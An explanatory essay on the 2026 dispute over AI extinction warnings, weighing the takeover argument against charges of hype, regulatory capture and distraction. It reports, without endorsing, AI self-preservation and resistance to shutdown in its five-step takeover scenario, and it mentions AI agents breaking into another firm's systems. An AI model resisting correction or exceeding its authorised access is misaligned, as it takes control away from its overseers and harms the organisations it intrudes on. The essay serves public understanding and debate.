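# Is AI catastrophe fearmongering? The dismissal of doom scenarios and the concern about complexity and unregulated deployment

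## The dispute and its terms

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence (AI) on the scale of a society or of humanity. Researchers, company heads and governments disagree about whether one is plausible enough to guide policy. Some think a machine more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Others regard this as science fiction, marketing, or a distraction from the harm AI already does. Still others doubt that scenario but worry anyway, because companies and governments are deploying AI faster than anyone can understand or regulate it. The argument was well under way by 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and a resignation in September 2026 brought it to a mass audience.

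### The quarrel of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. He had spent about three years in AI research, mostly at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In a thread on X he accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Two days later Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the thread had received more than 150 million views.

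Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

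Both men qualified the claim. Coxon told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction and that the worst they could do is break into computer systems and damage infrastructure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Hubinger rated the risk from present models as low in a follow-up post, which HuffPost Greece reproduced in *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. The warning is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet, so tests of today's chatbots cannot settle it outright. Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, as Mint noted in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. This is slightly at odds with his charge that neither company is acting responsibly. He explained that pressure to win a race would lead companies to cut corners later.

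The replies came quickly. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". *Dramatic insider warnings over AI fall flat with some in Silicon Valley*, a BBC report reposted by MyJoyOnline, quotes the investor Brad Gerstner calling it "ridiculous hyperbole" and reports that President Trump told reporters he had no concerns about extinction. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes chips for AI systems, said there was a "zero percent chance" of the world ending in 2030. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that Meta's former chief AI scientist was similarly confident. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called the whole reaction a panic and complained that journalists had hardly asked where the claims came from.

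The dispute divided the AI industry itself. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown, while Huang, Trump and the Chinese authorities dismissed their fears.

### How a language model learns, and how it comes to act

The systems in dispute are mostly language models, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the stage Coxon worked on, developers have the model guess each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of guesses, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct words more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue text fluently. Because much of the text records facts, arguments and computer code, the model can also answer questions and write software.

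Developers then train the model further. People rate its answers, or a program checks whether it has completed a task (for example, whether its code passes a test), and a similar adjustment makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This is called reinforcement learning. No one writes down the rules by which the finished model works at either stage. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that developers grow these systems more than they design them and are sometimes surprised by the outcome of training, as the Hungarian site Infostart reported in *„Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői”* (2026).

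A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to software tools and let it work through many steps with little human direction. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as new input, and the model writes the next command. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* gives browsing the internet and running code as typical tools. Agents can also start subagents and hand them parts of the job. Unlike a chatbot, an agent may act on its own mistake without waiting for a person to do so.

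### The takeover scenario

What Coxon and Hubinger fear is a version of an older argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it in roughly five steps:

1. Goals are hard to specify. Developers cannot state exactly what they want, and a system may fulfil the letter of an instruction with perverse results. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat.
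2. Almost any final goal gives a system reason to preserve itself, to gain resources, to improve its own abilities and to keep its goals unchanged, since all of these help with whatever the goal happens to be. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence.
3. AI improves itself rapidly. A system that can do AI research builds a better system, which is better at AI research in turn. The usual name for this cycle is recursive self-improvement, and for its runaway form an intelligence explosion, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965.
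4. The system resists correction. People notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to shut it down or change its goals. A system with reason to preserve itself and its goals would try to prevent this.
5. People lose control for good. A superintelligent system would anticipate and counter their attempts to regain it.

Doom scenarios do not require the AI to be malicious. In the standard example, which the journalist Jesse Singal repeats in *Will AI Kill You?*, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips turns the universe, including people, into paperclips.

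The conclusion follows only if every step holds. A badly specified goal by itself is a faulty product, which engineers routinely recall or repair. A sceptic therefore needs to refute only one step; the psychologist Steven Pinker, for instance, denies that high intelligence brings a drive to dominate. Hubinger's argument depends most on rapid self-improvement. Mint's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang rejects 'AI will end the world' claim* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote on 12 September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He meant AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. That is much less than an explosion, though an explosion would have to come from this process. Pachocki doubts that a dangerous system must be superintelligent in every respect. In a passage that CBS News quotes, he wrote that to become very useful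 or very dangerous, an AI "just needs to surpass enough" human capabilities.

A takeover is only one way AI could cause extinction. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish it from accidents and deliberate misuse, especially the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. They cite an experiment in which researchers used a system built to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Such misuse does not require the AI to have goals of its own, so refuting the takeover scenario does not show that AI could never cause extinction.

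### The dismissal and the complexity concern

Two positions respond to this scenario, and debate often runs them together.

*The dismissal:* warnings of AI catastrophe are fiction, self-serving or a distraction, and should not guide policy.

*The complexity concern:* the danger lies in systems too complex to understand, which companies and governments deploy without adequate rules.

The complexity concern assumes only that nobody can fully predict how AI systems behave, that they are widely used where failure would do serious harm, and that the rules are weak. Someone can hold it without accepting instrumental convergence, an intelligence explosion or a machine that resists shutdown. The concern also draws heavily on the ideas of tight coupling and cognitive debt. Tight coupling is a connection between parts so direct that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Cognitive debt is the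 understanding that people don't develop when they hand work to AI, and later lack when something fails.

*More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, published by the political site Talking Points Memo within days of Coxon's post, came close to this position. It found no basis for the extinction percentages and compared them to late-night talk in a dormitory. But it did not dismiss the warnings, because, it argued, developers are advancing a technology that acts on information far faster than any person can and often does things its developers did not intend.

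The takeover scenario is normally sudden. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. In a gradual scenario, many smaller harms or losses of human influence add up to a catastrophe without anyone seizing power; the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has developed a hypothesis of this kind. *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a column on TechCentral.ie, denies that a language model can decide to wipe out humanity, since it has no mind, but describes a "slow motion disaster" of lost jobs, concentrated wealth, economic collapse and a decaying ability to tell good from bad. The complexity concern fits most easily with gradual scenarios but does not imply them, because where systems are tightly coupled, years of unnoticed dependence could end in a very quick failure.

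### "Catastrophic" and "existential"

The size of the feared harm is also a source of confusion, and Swoboda and colleagues find that both sides describe it loosely. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who takes the danger seriously, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on existential risk, does much the same with "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks".

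The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risk to include both human extinction and outcomes from which humanity could never recover, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Swoboda and colleagues limit the term to extinction because the public debate is mostly about extinction. Their definition makes the arguments easier to test, but it excludes a permanent loss of control that people survive, which is the outcome many gradual scenarios describe. The wider definition is more helpful here because it includes that outcome. A catastrophe may be much less severe. A long failure of one country's power grid and hospitals would be a catastrophe for that country.

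Within a few days, Coxon told various outlets that AI could "kill us all", that things could be "out of control", and that there could be "a catastrophic outcome". These are different claims, and evidence against the strongest does not refute the other two.

### What a critic may reject

Critics of Coxon and Hubinger disputed different things. A critic may reject the doom scenario, distrust the speaker who vouches for it, or object to giving it priority over present harms.

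The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the scenario, at least for this decade. Even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, he argues, nobody has explained convincingly how they would get from there to the annihilation of the species. Yet he defends Coxon against false stories about his career and accepts him as a witness to what people inside the companies think. (Marcus does not accept the priority. He holds that a decade of such talk has mainly made the leading AI companies richer.)

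Clement Delangue took nearly the opposite position. He runs Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July. He wrote that asking Coxon about extinction is "like asking your AC guy about climate change". He was objecting to the speaker, and added that the claim itself was not necessarily wrong. A day later he offered to help with the safety measures that Amodei had proposed.

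Some critics may reject only the priority given to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues describe what they call the Distraction Argument, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI causes now by feeding hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, and steering companies' messages and politicians' bills towards the future. Someone could accept all of this and still believe that a takeover could happen. For example, Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, whom they cite, wants attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and lost privacy, but she could still think a takeover possible.

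Many critics combine these rejections. Huang gave extinction a zero per cent chance and supposed that those who warn of it have "ulterior reasons". In his title, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) rejects both the scenario and the priority given to it. He also says that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it.

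An attack on the speakers has some force here because the posts consisted largely of testimony and offered little argument. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in the *New York Times* that one Californian subculture, the Rationalists, has always discussed AI in apocalyptic terms, so such talk doesn't show that insiders have seen evidence others lack. Singal, who admits he sympathizes with the Rationalists, answers that a group's oddness is no reason to discount its claims. These points are compatible, because if Newport is right, the insiders' fear counts for less as evidence, but the strength of the argument's five steps doesn't change.

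Doubt about a takeover also does not settle a person's view of regulation. Marcus called for a national or international AI agency at a US Senate hearing in 2023, and he wanted "serious regulation", according to Terra Daily. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* calls talk of wiping out humanity imaginary and asks for effective rules against wrongful arrests, surveillance and discrimination. Even Huang wants governments to apply the law, but only existing law, such as liability for damage and security failures, as Dnews reported in *Αφεντικό της Nvidia*. Some opponents of new rules fear regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

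### Where the complexity concern falls among the camps

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) sort the debate into three narrative groups and read one manifesto from each. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, represents the existential-risk proponents. It predicts that a misaligned superintelligence will destroy humanity and calls for international action to halt or strictly control development. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. It claims that technology can solve every material problem and that regulation hinders it. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical AI scholars. It puts justice for marginalised communities first and defends the right to refuse a harmful system even when engineers can build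 it.

Accelerationists and critical scholars both reject the apocalyptic forecast but draw opposite conclusions. Accelerationists want fewer rules, while most critical scholars want more. The concern about complexity doesn't belong to any one camp. Like the existential-risk group, people who hold it fear that control could slip away and want binding limits. Like the critical scholars, they are interested in systems already in use and in who answers for them. All they may share with the accelerationists is doubt that AI will take over.

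The gap comes partly from the method. Oldenburg and Papyshev classify groups by how each assesses risk, use a single text for each, and describe the result as a snapshot. They argue more broadly that all three narratives treat the path of AI as fixed in advance. This fits Andreessen well but DAIR rather badly, since they themselves read DAIR as treating AI as something people can reshape or reject. Their stronger point, which comes from none of the three manifestos, is that institutions in healthcare, policing and finance are adopting AI with little democratic oversight, as though nobody had a choice.

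## The charge that warnings of catastrophe serve those who give them

Many of the replies to Coxon and Hubinger did not address the takeover scenario and instead asked who profits from it. Critics say that warnings of catastrophe advertise the power of the product, win rules that burden competitors, and draw attention away from the harm AI does now. These are claims about cause and effect, so the behaviour of companies, investors and legislators can provide evidence for or against them.

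### Danger as a selling point

The advertising charge is that when a company says its technology could destroy civilisation, investors and customers conclude that the technology must be extremely powerful, so they invest in the company or buy its products. On this account, the company, its shareholders and any employees who own part of it benefit from the warning.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, applies this to companies that badly need money. AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to go public in trillion-dollar offerings. To be worth that much, they have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and a technology that could end the species would be that powerful. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks a warning can be sincere and still work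 as a sales pitch, intentionally or not, and he doesn't accuse Coxon or Amodei of lying.

Richard Seymour is harsher in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and observes that years of doomsaying haven't hurt business. Ball is milder. He believes Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, and suggests only that alarmism "might even become a kind of salesmanship". In NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026), Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton said that he hesitates over talk of existential risk because it suits companies looking for immense investment. (The presenter disclosed that Anthropic gives NPR money.)

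Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, offers a theory of how talk of catastrophe could sustain investment for years. He uses "deep hype" to describe promises that a technology will transform civilisation at some vague later date. Nobody can check these promises now, so the excitement can continue. Ordinary hype concerns something expected soon, creates a fear of missing out, and often ends in disappointment when the product arrives. His example of deep hype is artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any intellectual task a person can. Much of the money for such projects comes from venture capital, which funds young, unprofitable companies in the hope of a few enormous returns. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of existential risk lets these investors present an extreme gamble as a moral duty to protect humanity's future.

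This explains how a threat can work as a promise. But his paper is theoretical and draws on statements by the leaders of the field, so we can't learn from it how much money came in because of fear and how much because the products sold. A claim that is hard to check also isn't necessarily hype, since an honest forecast about 2040 would be just as hard to check today. Coxon's warning fits the theory less well than most, because he named a near date, the end of this decade.

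If the advertising charge is right, warnings should attract investment. Swoboda and colleagues looked for this effect and found only that funding and talk of extinction increased over the same period. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. They argue that ChatGPT explains both increases more simply, since it showed investors what the technology could do and alarmed people for the same reason. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, concedes that AI stocks fell in the days after the September warnings. A few days' trading is weak evidence against the charge, especially as neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public.

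The companies' paid advertising also fits the charge poorly. Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI products and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes advertise help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If talk of danger helps sell AI, it probably works better on investors than on households.

Cal Newport mocks AI companies that warn of catastrophe and carry on. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. But Ford would lose customers, so anyone who says the AI warnings are advertising has to explain why AI companies don't lose theirs. The most likely explanation is that the warnings are always about the next product. Coxon himself says that current models can't cause extinction,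 so a customer can be impressed by the forecast and still feel safe using today's chatbot.

The charge therefore plausibly describes how some investors hear the warnings, but there is much less evidence that it explains why people give them.

### Rules that competitors cannot afford

Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain and co-founded the teaching company Coursera, has made the commercial charge for years. In a letter in his newsletter, The Batch (2024), he listed five incentives to spread fear of AI:

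1. Companies that train large models can get governments to burden their competitors.
2. Entrepreneurs can interest investors in a technology that sounds powerful enough to destroy the world.
3. Fear is a cheap way to attract attention.
4. It lets a company or a legislator play the saviour.
5. New rules create customers for businesses that help others comply with them.

Only some of these rewards go to AI companies. On the last point, Ng alleged that a prominent backer of a California AI safety bill had an undisclosed conflict of interest.

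He has since put most weight on the first incentive, accusing AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he explains it from the point of view of a company that has spent billions of dollars training a model. If a research group or a rival publishes a model that anyone may download and use for free, the company can no longer charge as much for its own. If the company can persuade legislators that such models are dangerous, the legislators may require tests, paperwork or liability that a free project cannot afford. The investor Steve Eisman told CNBC much the same. In Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, he describes AI companies as having no "moats", or barriers that keep rivals out, and accuses them of trying to "manufacture a crisis that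 will create regulation".

A company with this plan would ask for rules that it can meet and its rivals can't. California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers liable for unintended harms such as cyberattacks, but only if their models were above a certain size, measured partly by a training cost of $100 million. A university group or a small start-up that trained its own model would have been exempt. However, the bill also required a switch for disabling a model in an emergency, and The Batch objected that nobody can guarantee this for a model that others have already downloaded and altered. This is a narrower kind of capture than large companies shutting out small ones, because the bill would have hurt rich companies that give their models away more than rich companies that keep them private.

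The evidence of what AI companies want is mixed. The slowdown that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for in September would hold back their own companies, though it might also preserve their lead. Yet when the European Union invited companies to comply early with parts of its AI Act, Anthropic, Meta, Apple and TikTok were among the firms that didn't sign up. Dekeyser thinks AI companies would rather regulate themselves than have governments oversee them.

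If Dekeyser is right, the capture charge is hard to sustain, because a company that wants only self-regulation isn't trying to burden its competitors with binding law. Critics sometimes accuse the same companies of both, and both could be true only if the companies ask for regulation in general while resisting particular bills. Checking this would require knowing what each company's lobbyists asked for on each bill. The total they spent would be little help, because companies can spend money to oppose a rule as easily as to support it.

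The industry uses plenty of its influence to oppose new rules. Huang opposes a broad slowdown, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta holds that competition and liability already give companies enough reason to be safe. Ng supports a White House proposal of March 2026 that would let federal rules override state laws limiting AI development. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday*, describes the entire debate as a struggle over who gets to define danger, in which lobbyists try to sway the rules, hardware companies publicly rebut the warnings, and the public is absent. On this account, the people who reassure us also have interests. Nvidia sells chips to companies racing each other and would lose sales if they slowed down.

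Both sides cite other industries as precedents. Ng (2026) writes in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that oil companies worked for years to make people afraid of nuclear power. But those companies were spreading fear of someone else's product, while OpenAI and Anthropic are warning about their own. Swoboda and colleagues point to the tobacco and energy industries, which usually played down the risks of their products, so companies that exaggerate such risks would be unusual.

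Regulatory capture helps explain why a company might prefer one safety rule to another. A licence that only three firms can obtain should make anyone suspicious. But capture explains the warnings less well, since some of them came long before there was a market to protect.

### Attention taken from present harms

The distraction charge does not depend on whether the people giving the warnings believe them. Lennard writes that speculating about billionaires' private views wastes time, because talk of existential risk is in any case "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms. She finds the timing suspicious because the September warnings came while Americans were organising against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Newspaper space, committee hearings and enforcement budgets are limited, so if extinction takes up more of them, the companies face less pressure over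 what their products already do.

In The Seattle Focal's *UW's Emily Bender* (2026), published in November as Anthropic debuted on Wall Street, the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender warns that hype is steering regulators towards hypothetical risks while workers, communities and public services suffer concrete harm. She has also objected to how news reports decide who counts as an expert. Ball, who quotes her on this, argues that the industry has long been allowed to set the terms of the debate and has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He adds that they now seem to believe it. He calls instead for urgent legislation against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright violation and political deepfakes.

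Warnings about rogue machines may also shift blame from companies to their AI. Dekeyser objects that people discuss the "rogue AI" rather than the company that created the conditions for its behaviour. Ng wants far less regulation than most of these critics, but he also warns that businesses have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it", and he would hold the people in charge responsible.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the Distraction Argument in two premises:

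1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives who favour self-regulation dominate policy debate, and turns companies' messages and politicians' bills towards the future.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

*Conclusion:* talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

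The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They argue that nobody has shown that such talk increases investment, and that more investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives are prominent because of their wealth and power, and many academics and civil society figures signed the same warnings.

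Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, an immediate failure that was damaging the company's brand. In the same year, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company's employment agreements stopped staff from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted to spread fear about AI would be unlikely to silence employees who could warn about its risks.

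Their evidence about politicians comes mostly from the United States. In 2024 Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content, and vetoed SB 1047, which focused on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues reply to the second premise that attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They allow that some choices compete. Removing biased text from training data, for instance, might reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent a takeover. Overall they judge the argument "largely unsupported".

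Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. That is a reason to check their examples, which are public. A more serious problem is that the examples show only that politicians and companies still dealt with present harms while others discussed extinction, not that they dealt with them as much as they otherwise would have. *Big bang, low bar* recounts how existential risk from AI reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and a British government summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and heads of government have limited time. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international summits naturally deal with global dangers, as climate summits deal with warming before air pollution. This is reasonable, but in saying so they concede that the summit put some dangers ahead of others.

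Interviews with people who signed the pause letter suggest that the two worries often go together. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports that the expert signatories did not all share the letter's existential fears, and that each of them described immediate features of AI that disturbed them. Joe Kwon, whose research aims to make models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, would have been content if the letter drew attention to risks and proposed regulations, even if no pause followed. For him a letter about losing control of civilisation was a way to get people to look at problems much closer to hand. (It follows that a long list of signatures is poor evidence of how many experts expect a catastrophe.)

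### Do extinction headlines make people care less about bias and jobs?

The best direct test of distraction concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 from the United States, the second 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 from the United States. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts, about AI's existential threats, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

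Participants then rated existential and immediate risks on whether AI could cause each harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

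| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
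| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI capable of existential harm. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harm, and in the first study they increased it. The exception was Study 2, where participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed significance after adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check such results, and the drop did not reappear in its larger sample. In every group of that study, participants thought AI more capable of immediate harm than of existential harm, and thought immediate harm more likely.

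*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The participants rated each harm separately, so they could give both a high score, but a legislature that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. The control group read nothing, whereas a newspaper article on extinction takes the place of another article. Five headlines in one survey are also very different from weeks of coverage. The participants were members of the public, while Bender's complaint is about regulators. A test of her claim would compare hearings, bills, enforcement staff and research grants before and after a surge of extinction talk, ideally using a country without such a surge as a comparison.

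Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that campaigns centred on extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and the lack of any connection to their own lives. Concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Ng reported in March 2026 that a British group had similarly found that messages about warfare and the environment worked better than those about extinction. These findings make it less likely that talk of extinction crowds out other worries. They are also in tension with Ng's remark that such talk has been "great PR", although a message can get a company talked about without persuading anyone.

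### Warnings from people with less to gain

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies to all three charges together. He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Three scientists shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio also turned to campaigning. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

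Other people who warn of catastrophe have given up money or risked losing it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him shares worth $2 million. Alexander estimates that Coxon probably gave up millions.

Alexander's second argument is that Amodei was already debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried publicly that a race between companies would make them neglect safety, and he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, to work on the problem. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid such a race. He later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money. This is only Hedley's account, but it suggests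 that at least one executive did not think safety talk was good for business.

This is strong evidence against a plot. Someone inventing a danger to raise a share price would not start before there were shares, or give up his own. But it doesn't show that all the cynical stories are "clearly false", as Alexander concludes. Serazio and Lennard explicitly allow that the speakers may be sincere. Amodei could have believed in the danger since 2013 and still find in 2026 that his belief helps him raise money. The effect on investors or newspapers depends on the audience, so the speaker's history can't rule it out.

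Warnings can also bring rewards other than money. Ng has seen people make mild statements about danger, receive praise and attention, and become more alarmist over time. He suggests that the wish to appear consistent then keeps them going. The 2013 debate shows that Amodei did not invent his fears for profit, but his partner in it was Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute still produces the starkest predictions of doom. If many of today's warners learned the argument in the same small circle, agreement among fifty of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people who reached the conclusion separately.

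### When a motive matters

A warning can be true even if the person giving it benefits, as when a company that sells smoke alarms warns about fires. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk may have selfish reasons for wanting a slowdown, but argue that dismissing the danger could itself be catastrophic. Talking Points Memo similarly criticizes those who replied that the companies are "just trying to scare us", a response it considers too convenient for people who already distrust the companies. Even Ng admits that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about the effects of policies.

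When we have to take someone's word about a danger, their motive matters because it affects how much more likely they are to warn us if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose we think a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a company would warn us nine times in ten if the danger were real but, because it profits from warnings, six times in ten if it weren't. Its warning multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and raises our estimate only to about 14 per cent. An employee who has to give up a fortune to speak may warn less often, perhaps five times in ten if the danger is real and one time in ten if it isn't. The employee's warning multiplies the odds by 5 and raises our estimate to about 36 per cent.

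The figures are invented, but they show why a costly warning deserves more weight than a profitable one. They also show that a sincere warning can be weak evidence. If the employee comes from a circle in which most people expect disaster whatever the evidence, the chance of a false warning may be four in ten instead of one in ten. His resignation is just as honest and costly, but it now raises our estimate only from 10 to about 12 per cent. The same calculation applies to reassurance. Huang would probably say there was no danger whether or not there was any, so his "zero percent" is very weak evidence.

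How much of this discount to apply depends on the claim. Marcus separates what Coxon is in a position to know, such as his colleagues' opinions, from matters outside his expertise. When a company reports that its own model broke into another firm's systems, the victim and outside investigators can check the account, and after that the company's motives hardly matter. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is far harder to check, and Ball complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at it. Without a published method, we can trust the number only as far as we trust Hubinger's judgement, and his sincerity isn't evidence that his judgement is good.

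## The charge that an AI takeover is science fiction

The takeover scenario could be sound even if every warning served somebody's interests. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks it isn't, and has doubted such scenarios in print since *Enlightenment Now* (2018). On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who denies that AI safety is a corporate plot, challenged him on X to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called such debates a spectator sport and apologised for any offence he had given, but stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". His first example was the machine that turns people's bodies into paperclips. Alexander soon replied with his own open letter, and Pinker answered in November with a far longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

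Alexander and Pinker agree on more than their tone suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satire that judges their exchange in the novelist's voice, Hollis Robbins notes that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it. They disagree about what kind of thing an intelligent machine is, and most objections to the takeover scenario depend on the answer.

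### Plots that people know from films

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has suggested that AI may already amount to something like artificial general intelligence. But in an interview with Yascha Mounk, he called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and said people fear it mainly because they have seen it in films for years. He compared its likelihood to that of aliens landing tomorrow and deciding to wipe us out. In an article for the magazine Persuasion, a veteran of the computer industry also traces the fear to robots running amok on screen. Ball adds that AI companies have exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines.

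This may well explain why the public finds the idea easy to believe, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. Most people know about asteroid impacts from films too, and asteroids do strike the Earth. None of the five steps in the takeover argument relies on a film, and filmmakers have also drawn on the ideas of researchers. I. J. Good had already introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion when he advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

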